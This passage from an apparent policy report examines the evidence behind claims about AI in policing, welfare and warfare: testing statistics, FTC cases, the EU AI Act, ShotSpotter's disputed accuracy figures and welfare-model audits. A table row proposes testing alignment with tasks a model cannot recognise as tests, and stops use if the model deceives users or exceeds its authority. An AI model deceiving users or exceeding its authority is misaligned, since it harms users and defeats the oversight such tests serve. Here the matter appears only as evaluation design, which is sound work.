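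Haddon-Cave calls this "paper safety". People writing military safety cases tended to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of asking why it might not be, and auditors checked compliance with the process but not the argument itself. He still considers safety cases invaluable, but wanted the armed forces to write short "risk cases" themselves, with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. A police force could easily repeat the Nimrod mistakes by paying its supplier to write the safety case and never consulting the officers who use the cameras.

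### How much testing a claim needs

The test counts in the table come from the same rule as the 30,000 tests for the strictest engineering grade. After *n* independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The 3 appears because the chance of *n* trials without a failure is close to *e*<sup>−*np*</sup> when the failure rate *p* is small, and *e*<sup>−3</sup> is about 5%. A hundred trials without a failure therefore show only that the rate is probably below 3%.

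For a claim of "below one in 10,000", one failure raises the number of trials needed from 30,000 to about 47,000, and two raise it to about 63,000. A system also has to be much better than the threshold to have a good chance of passing. A system with a true failure rate of exactly one in 10,000 would get through 30,000 trials without a failure only 5% of the time, compared with about 74% for a system with a rate of one in 100,000.

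A claim about every group requires enough trials with each group. To show that false alerts affect fewer than one in 1,000 members of a group, a force needs about 3,000 trials with members of that group without a false alert. If the group makes up 2% of the population, a random crowd would need 150,000 people to include that many members.

#### Related errors and new conditions

Trials are worth much less if their errors are related. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of live facial recognition, three people triggered all seven false alerts, presumably because someone who looks like a person on the watchlist will look like that person on the next walk too. If testers film *m* people *k* times each, and the results for the same person have a correlation of *ρ*, then the trials are worth roughly

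*mk* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With 300 people, 100 walks each and a correlation of 0.5, the 30,000 walks are worth only about 594. Even if there were no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 0.5% instead of 0.01%.

The trials also have to resemble real use. Wang and colleagues discuss the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that American courts use before trial. Its training data covered 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions, but in some of the places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data. If the data implied a 20% risk for a certain type of defendant, the true risk there might be about 2%, so courts that relied on the tool would detain too many people.

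Conditions can also change after a system passes its tests. Police may update the software or add names to the watchlist, and fraudsters may learn which details make a claim look suspicious. The agency then needs new trials, because the old ones no longer reflect how the system performs.

#### Defining a failure

Testers have to define failure before they can count failures, and failure is hard to define when a model writes free text. A summary of a witness statement might contain only true sentences but leave out the suspect's alibi. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) concludes that nobody can quantify the accuracy of general-purpose AI across everything it might write. It recommends that the police pause operational use of such AI until there is adequate evidence.

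No single accuracy figure can cover everything a general-purpose model does, but a police force can still measure how well the model does one job. If the job is summarising statements, the force could decide in advance that leaving out an alibi is a failure, then ask lawyers to compare a sample of summaries with the original statements. The lawyers would disagree about some summaries, and the force could report how often. Good results on this task would not show that the same model ranks suspects well.

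### What the law requires

#### American advertising law

The US Federal Trade Commission expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they advertise them. How much evidence this takes depends partly on what would happen if the claim were false. Claims that an AI system is safe, precise or aligned should likewise require more evidence when the potential harm is greater.

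In November 2024 the FTC took action against Evolv, whose AI-powered scanners look for weapons in more than 800 American schools. The FTC's complaint alleged that Evolv had falsely advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons, and had claimed without adequate support that they were more accurate than metal detectors and cut labour costs by 70%. In 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. When the school raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50%.

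Evolv had also boasted of a test by a "fully independent third party". *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises the allegation that Evolv helped design the test and remove negative information from the report. The settlement required Evolv to stop misrepresenting its scanners and to let some schools cancel their contracts.

A week or so later the FTC announced a case against IntelliVision, which had advertised facial recognition software with "zero gender or racial bias". The FTC said the company had no evidence for this and had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, not the millions it claimed. IntelliVision settled, and the FTC later finalised an order that forbids the company from making claims about accuracy or bias without "competent and reliable testing". The FTC didn't need to show that the software was biased, because making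 the claim without evidence was enough. Since both companies settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

The FTC has since changed course on some AI cases. In December 2025 it set aside an order against Rytr, a writing tool that people could use to produce fake reviews, saying the order unduly burdened innovation. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, describes this as the first action under a Trump administration plan requiring the agency to review all its orders. But the Rytr case was about what customers might do with the product, not false claims about it.

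The FTC still pursues companies that exaggerate what their AI can do. It resolved a case against Growth Cave in January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving “AI-washing”* (2026). In August the FTC (2026) finalised orders that require Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 to settle charges that they deceived customers about an AI marketing service.

A newer proposal could make fairness claims harder to support. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy under which companies might be deceiving consumers if they distort a model's output for undisclosed ideological reasons. It criticised Colorado's AI Act, a law against algorithmic discrimination, for apparently coercing companies into altering their models' output. If the FTC adopts this view, a company that adjusts its software to equalise error rates between groups without disclosing it might risk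 breaking the law.

American advertising law also leaves a large gap, because the FTC regulates businesses and not police forces or armies. It can punish a supplier for an unsupported claim, but not a police chief who repeats the claim to the public.

#### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act classes many uses of AI in policing and welfare as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the training data for bias, keep logs, make human oversight possible and state how accurate the system is. Public bodies must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. For face recognition, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national lawmakers can exempt the police if they consider this disproportionate.

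These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Raposo calls the changes more cosmetic than real, so the delay has not satisfied those who think the Act demands too much.

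People who want strict thresholds also have reason to be dissatisfied. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't define that level, and developers assess their own compliance for most high-risk uses.

The Act also makes exceptions for the police, who register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public can't see. In an emergency, they can start using a system before they get approval. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it requires no evidence about the uses that can kill the most people. British forces are also outside it, because Britain has left the EU.

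#### Weapons

The 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires its member countries to review whether a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, would break international law. They don't have to publish the review, and the treaty sets no maximum error rate. It is unclear whether software that only suggests targets needs a review. The United States has not joined the treaty, but it reviews its weapons under its own policies.

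The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, requires realistic tests and further tests after important changes. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development starts and again before use, although the deputy defence secretary can waive this review for urgent military need. The review probably doesn't cover Maven, which only suggests targets. The directive sets no limit on mistaken attacks.

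The AI Now Institute complains that company secrets and military classification keep evaluations away from independent experts. An army can't publish every test result, because an enemy could exploit the faults revealed. But an independent inspector with a security clearance could see the results and tell lawmakers whether the system met its threshold.

### The least evidence for each claim

Before an agency starts a project, it should decide which results would make it stop, and give someone outside the project the power to enforce that decision. Otherwise its staff can explain away each bad result and ask for more time. When Amsterdam stopped its welfare model after a bad pilot, the project's manager wanted about 12 more months. A limit agreed beforehand might have settled whether to continue.

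The table gives the minimum evidence needed to support each kind of claim. Every field test should use the version and settings that the organisation will use in practice. Good results would support the claim, but they would not show that the organisation should have the role.

| Claim | Field test | Baseline | Results by group | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system is accurate | Recall, false positive rate and positive predictive value, with the threshold and base rate | Current staff, or no screening | All three measures for each group | Any measure is worse than the agreed limit |
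| The system is fair | Wrongful flags among live cases, with the measure of fairness named | The bias of current decisions | Each protected group, with a list of those not tested | The gap between groups exceeds the agreed limit |
| A human decides | Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Reviewers without the software, and the software alone | Errors that reviewers miss for each group | Reviewers miss more errors than the limit allows |
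| Attacks are precise | Misses, wrong identifications and civilian deaths, with a record of what AI did in each strike | Similar strikes without AI | Civilian deaths by age, sex and type of place | A strike hits a protected site, until investigators find the cause |
| The platform catches abuse | Recall and wrongful removals, from a random sample of all posts | Human moderators or the previous software | Each language and dialect | Either measure passes its limit in any language |
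| The model is safe | Failure rate in one stated use, against a public threshold, with a safety case | The existing method, or not doing the task | Harm to users, bystanders and each group at risk | Failures exceed the threshold, or the model changes without new tests |
| The model is aligned | Obedience to stated rules in realistic tasks that the model can't recognise as tests | Other models, or trained staff | Results under the maker's, customer's and user's rules, and for each group affected | The model deceives its users or exceeds its authority more often than the limit allows |

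## How auditors test the claims

An organisation that publishes evidence of this kind can still make mistakes in it or leave out the awkward parts, so somebody has to check. The auditor may be a government inspector, a paid consultant or a journalist, but the procedure is much the same:

1. Write down the exact claim.
2. Find its numerator, its denominator and the population it covers.
3. Trace it to the test that produced it.
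4. Recompute it from records of real use.
5. Break the result down by group and place.
6. Compare it with the baseline that the organisation says it improves on.
7. Ask whether the claim, if true, answers the objection that people actually raised.

An auditor can often do the first three steps using only public documents, and those steps may be enough to show that an impressive figure means very little.

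### ShotSpotter's 97% accuracy

More than 170 American cities and towns have adopted ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system, according to *I studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City* (Piza, 2024). Sensors around a neighbourhood pick up loud bangs, and software works out where each one came from. A company employee then listens to the recording and decides, ideally within a minute, whether to alert the police. Chicago's police treated an alert like a gun crime in progress, so a firework mistaken for a gunshot could bring armed officers expecting a gunman.

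ShotSpotter, since renamed SoundThinking, advertised a "97% accuracy rate, including a 0.5% false positive rate" across all its customers over two years. The company said that the figures came from police reports and that a data firm had confirmed them.

#### How errors entered the figure

Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), the confirmation that ShotSpotter had commissioned, explains how ShotSpotter counted errors. An alert counted as an error only if a police force reported it and ShotSpotter's own staff reviewed the report and agreed. ShotSpotter counted every other alert as correct, even if officers had searched the street and found nothing. A police chief would probably take the accuracy figure to mean that about 97 alerts in 100 are about real gunfire, but this method of counting can't show that.

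Suppose that fireworks cause 20% of alerts, and that the police report one in 50 of these mistakes. The company would then calculate that only 0.4% of its alerts were false. Officers have little reason to file a report when they find an empty street, because they don't know whether the alert was wrong.

Edgeworth Analytics checked the company's records and arithmetic for 672,496 alerts from 2019 to 2021 and calculated an accuracy of 97.69%. Leaving out the customers who reported the fewest errors lowered the figure by less than one percentage point. This sensible check shows only that the result wasn't due to a few customers who under-report errors. If nearly every police force fails to report most false alerts, leaving out the worst tenth changes very little. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) repeats the method for another year, with almost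 the same result.

#### What police records showed

The New York City Comptroller, the city's elected financial watchdog, went to the police department's own records. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, published in 2024, gives these results for June 2023:

| What officers concluded | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
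| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |
| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% |
| Total | 940 | 100% |

If officers classified the confirmed and unfounded alerts correctly, ShotSpotter's positive predictive value that month was between 13% and 95%. Even at 95%, the share of false alerts would be ten times what was advertised. One month in one city can't refute an average for all customers, but San Diego's police also judged 72 of 584 alerts (12%) unfounded, according to Techdirt's *ShotSpotter Employees Not Only Have The Power To Alter Gunshot Reports*.

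*The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), by the Chicago Office of Inspector General, covers 50,176 alerts over 17 months, of which 4,556 led to evidence of a gun crime. The office reported this as 9.1%, but 8,346 of the alerts had no recorded outcome. Without those alerts, the share is 10.9%. The office also kept about 8,400 records marked as duplicates. If these are mostly the records without outcomes, 10.9% is the better figure. The difference is small, but it shows that auditors also need to check which records they count.

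#### The company's reply

SoundThinking called it "erroneous and a perilous assumption" to treat an unconfirmed shooting as a false alert. People who fire guns run away, sometimes after picking up the shell casings, and Piza adds that revolvers don't leave casings. An executive told Smart Cities Dive that police find more evidence when they return in daylight.

The company is right about this, but New York City Comptroller Brad Lander ignored the point. His office's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) quotes him as saying that false positives send police to "car backfires and other loud noises nearly 87 percent of the time". He got that figure by adding the unconfirmed alerts to the unfounded ones.

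But if an empty street doesn't show whether an alert was true or false, the company's own figure is also in doubt, because ShotSpotter counted those alerts as true.

Comparing ShotSpotter with 911 calls partly avoids the problem, because shell casings are just as hard to find after a 911 call. In a federally funded study, Piza and his colleagues found that incidents in Kansas City's ShotSpotter area were 15% more likely than 911 calls to be classed as unfounded. ShotSpotter therefore looks somewhat less reliable than the public, but not nearly as unreliable as Lander suggested, unless most 911 callers are also wrong.

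#### A score that false alerts improve

New York's contract required ShotSpotter to score at least 90% on this formula:

score = alerts sent / (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed).

False alerts raise this score because they count as alerts sent. In Manhattan in 2022, ShotSpotter sent 1,518 alerts and missed or dismissed 213 shootings, for a score of 88%. Another 400 false alerts about fireworks would have raised the score to 90%. Facebook's proactive rate had a similar flaw, because ignoring users' complaints raised it.

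The formula also counted missed shootings only if the police had confirmed them, but counted alerts whether or not they were confirmed. In each month the auditors sampled, the police had confirmed at most 20% of the city's alerts. If 20% of Manhattan's alerts were confirmed, ShotSpotter detected about 304 confirmed shootings and missed 213, a recall of 59%.

Lander's office complained that the contract rewards over-reporting and has no penalty for false alerts. SoundThinking replied that its contracts contain performance standards and penalties, which is true, but the penalties are for missed shots, not false alerts.

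#### Who gets the alerts

Chicago put its sensors only on the South and West Sides, where most of the city's violent crime happens and most residents are Black or Latino. Piza found that an alert led to stops and arrests about as often as a 911 call did, with a similar racial pattern in most cases. This is good evidence against the claim that alerts make officers more biased than calls do.

Chicago's 911 calls about gunfire did not decrease, so the gunshot alerts brought additional police visits to the same neighbourhoods. The Chicago Office of Inspector General linked 1,056 alerts to documented stops of 1,740 people, and officers recovered a gun after 152 of those alerts. The inspectors also found that some officers cited the frequency of alerts in an area when explaining why they had stopped someone. A false alert might therefore affect people who were not near the sound that triggered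 it.

#### Comparison with emergency calls

Police defend ShotSpotter mainly because it is faster than waiting for a call. Public figures for New York suggested that officers responded to alerts about five minutes sooner than to calls, but the response time for calls also covered robberies, burglaries and other emergencies. When the Comptroller's auditors compared alerts only with calls about outdoor gunfire, the advantage fell to 1 minute 38 seconds.

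That figure leaves out the time people take to call. In Kansas City, alerts arrived an average of 93 seconds before the first 911 call. If New Yorkers take as long to call, the total advantage would be a little over three minutes, which could save somebody who is bleeding to death. Nobody had called 911 at all about 33 of the 122 shootings confirmed in June 2023. Officers spent 427 hours that month on alerts they couldn't confirm, or about 13 hours for each confirmed shooting they would not otherwise have heard about.

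South Side Weekly reports that Chicago's police calculated from officers' own logs that they reached ShotSpotter alerts more than two minutes faster than 911 calls, but researchers who used GPS records from patrol cars found a gap of only about ten seconds. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2026) cites a Detroit study that found no meaningful effect on response times. Topper, an economist, studied the spread of ShotSpotter across Chicago and found that it slowed the response to 911 calls, with officers dispatched 23% more slowly and arriving 13% later.

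The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reports that responses to other serious emergencies became 4.2 minutes faster in the areas that lost their sensors in September 2024. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* points out that responses also became two minutes faster in areas that never had sensors, so at most 2.2 minutes could be due to the change. The company adds that the analysis compared a summer with a winter. These criticisms are fair, and Robert Vargas, who wrote the analysis, acknowledged that he had not meant to "establish definitive causation", according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026).

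The company's best evidence is an estimate by the University of Chicago Crime Lab that ShotSpotter saved about 85 lives a year in Chicago. The researchers compared shootings on either side of police district boundaries and found that victims were about four percentage points less likely to die in areas with sensors. Those areas had 2,124 shootings in 2023, and four percent of that is about 85. The researchers estimated only about a three in four chance that the effect was real. Piza found no reduction in fatal shootings in Chicago or Kansas City, and no increase in the share of shootings that police solved.

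If the Crime Lab is right, ShotSpotter may be worth having even if half of its alerts are false. So the advertised accuracy, besides being poorly supported, was a poor defence of the system. Even a well-supported figure would not address objections to extra stops in Black neighbourhoods, and a mayor who wants to save lives needs to know the system's effect on deaths.

Cities are still making decisions about gunshot detection without good evidence of whether it works. Buchanan (2026) reports in *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* that Phoenix renewed its $6 million contract despite limited data on the technology's effectiveness. In Chicago, nearly 72% of voters asked for a replacement system in November, according to WTTW News' *New Survey Finds Support for Gunshot Detection System* (2026), and the city now plans to test several companies' products. Lum (2026)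 reports in *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement* that the council has given officials 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay.

### Rotterdam: an audit with the model in hand

Unlike the ShotSpotter auditors, who had records of what happened but not the software, journalists investigating Rotterdam's welfare system obtained the software itself. From 2017 to 2021 the city used a machine learning model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules, and investigated people with high scores. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, asked agencies across Europe to disclose how such systems worked, and Rotterdam eventually handed over its model. Lighthouse and *Wired* magazine published their reconstruction of the system in March 2023.

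The journalists could run the model on their own computers, change one detail in a profile and see how the score changed. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch tended to raise it. They could also see how the model used its 315 inputs. Some recorded whether a caseworker had left a comment about a person, but the model couldn't read the comments, so it treated praise and criticism alike.

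This kind of experiment shows which inputs change the model's output, and the city could not easily dispute that evidence. But changing only "man" to "woman" can produce a profile that fits almost no real person, so the journalists also created realistic profiles based on the model's training data.

But the scores alone could not show how many honest people the city had wrongly investigated. As in Amsterdam, the training data covered only people already under investigation and did not separate fraud from innocent mistakes.

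### Sweden: an audit with only the outcomes

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency has used machine learning to look for benefit fraud since 2013. It refused to explain its system to journalists from Lighthouse and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet*, but they obtained data that a separate government inspectorate had collected for an earlier review. The journalists published their findings in November 2024.

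The data covered about 6,000 claims from 2017 for a benefit paid to parents who stay home with a sick child. The system had picked most of these claims for investigation, but the agency had chosen about 1,000 at random. The random claims were the most valuable because they showed how common errors were among women, men, immigrants and other groups as a whole, not only among the people the system had flagged. Without them, the agency could have replied that it flagged some groups more often only because they made more mistakes.

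The journalists found that the system disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without degrees, and that it did badly on several standard measures of fairness. The agency said it complied with the law. Since the journalists never saw the model, they could not say which inputs caused the disparities. They also could not rule out that the agency had improved the model since 2017.

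### What each kind of access can show

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors of advanced AI need much more than black-box access, which only lets them send inputs to a model and read its outputs. They may miss a rare failure if they don't think of the input that causes it. With white-box access, auditors can also use the model's internal numbers to search for failures systematically, or retrain the model to see which dangerous abilities remain. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have what they call "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data and the results of the developer's own tests.

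The table adds outcome records, which matter most for systems that are already making decisions about people.

| Access | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Failures on the inputs tried, and different treatment of matched cases | Rare failures, and their causes |
| The model itself | Which inputs change the result, and faults that are hard to find from outside | What happened to the people it scored |
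| Design documents and training data | Whether the developer measured the right thing, and which tests gave bad results | Whether the system in use matches the documents |
| Records of outcomes | Wrongful flags in real use, by group | Why they happened, and errors among people nobody checked |

Auditors sometimes do better to ask for evidence from outside the model than for more access to it. An auditor could learn little from ShotSpotter's code about whether anybody fired a gun on a particular night. The journalists who examined Amsterdam's welfare model needed both the model and the pilot's results to find the model's new bias.

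Companies reasonably worry that auditors will leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work on the company's premises, or run their tools remotely without being able to copy the model. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, is about outside researchers who have no such arrangement. Longpre and colleagues want companies to promise not to ban or sue those who report flaws in good faith.

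Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 that auditors of leading AI companies should state how much assurance their audits provide, on a four-level scale. The lowest level is a limited inspection over a fixed period, and the highest is continuous checking designed to withstand deception by the company. Readers could then tell how rigorous an audit was, which they can't learn from the word "audited" alone.

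### The auditor's own weaknesses

Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warned in 2022 of "audit washing", in which a weak audit makes a harmful system look acceptable. They argued that calling a review an "audit" means little unless people know who conducted it, what it covered and which standard it used. Without that information, a company can buy a favourable report and use it to discourage further questions.

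The organisation that pays usually decides what the auditor will examine. In 2021 HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, announced that an outside audit had found its assessments "work as advertised" on fairness. The auditors had examined only one use, hiring people early in their careers. They may have done that well, but readers of the announcement could easily have thought they had cleared the whole product. Deloitte's approval of Amsterdam's welfare model was also limited, because it came before the pilot in which the model failed.

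Paid auditors also want to be hired again. This doesn't make them dishonest, and Edgeworth explained ShotSpotter's method clearly enough for a reader to see the fault in it. But a company that didn't want to be asked about alerts that nobody checked could commission an audit that didn't cover them.

Auditors the company doesn't pay have other incentives. An elected comptroller benefits from exposing waste, and a journalist who spends a year on a model would rather find a scandal than report that the model works. Both should publish their data and methods so that the people they criticise can check them, as SoundThinking checked the Chicago analysis.

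A law that requires audits may not help much if organisations can decide whether it applies to them. New York City requires bias audits for some hiring software, but when Lucas Wright and colleagues looked at 391 employers in 2024, they found audit reports from only 18. Employers could decide that their software played too small a part in hiring to count, so nobody could tell how many of the employers without reports were breaking the law.

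### Making an audit harder to mislead

Research shows that an audited party can look compliant when it is not, so auditors should rely as little as possible on evidence that the organisation selects for them.

Auditors can make a good start with records kept by someone other than the party making the claim. In Chicago, patrol cars logged their positions automatically, so the GPS data did not depend on when officers remembered to press a button. Journalists checked Geolitica's crime predictions against crimes that the public had reported to the police. Auditors cannot make such checks when nobody keeps the records, as with the American air strikes for which the military could not say whether it had used AI.

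Unannounced tests can help when ordinary records don't show what really happened. A city choosing a gunshot detector could have officers fire live rounds into a bullet trap, and let off fireworks, at times and places the company doesn't know. After 300 shots and 300 fireworks, the city would have good estimates of the share of gunshots the detector catches and the share of fireworks that cause alerts, without needing shell casings as evidence. It would still need each neighbourhood's base rates of gunfire and other loud noises to work out how many alerts would be false.

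Legal powers matter most when an organisation refuses to cooperate. The Swedish journalists succeeded because an inspectorate had collected the data and public-records law let them ask for it. Since October 2025, the EU's Digital Services Act has let approved researchers demand unpublished data from the largest online platforms. The EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission request access to general-purpose models, including their source code.

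However, the power to inspect a system does not give auditors the power to stop its use. In February 2025, Lander's office refused to register ShotSpotter's renewed contract because of procedural errors. It said the audit had played no part in the decision, because the law allowed it to review only the procedure.

### Warning signs

- The organisation counts silence as success. ShotSpotter treated an alert as correct unless the police complained and the company agreed.
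- More mistakes would improve the score, as with New York's formula for gunshot alerts.
- The comparison is with something different. ShotSpotter's five-minute advantage in New York came from comparing gunfire alerts with calls about all sorts of emergencies.
- A critic counts unknown cases as errors, as Lander did with his 87%.
- An audit confirms the arithmetic but not the facts behind it, as Edgeworth's did.
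- An audit of one use appears in an announcement about the whole product, as at HireVue.
- The approval came before the system met real cases. Deloitte approved Amsterdam's model before the pilot.
- The agency won't release outcomes that would settle the question, as in Sweden.
- Nobody recorded when the system was used, as with the American strikes.
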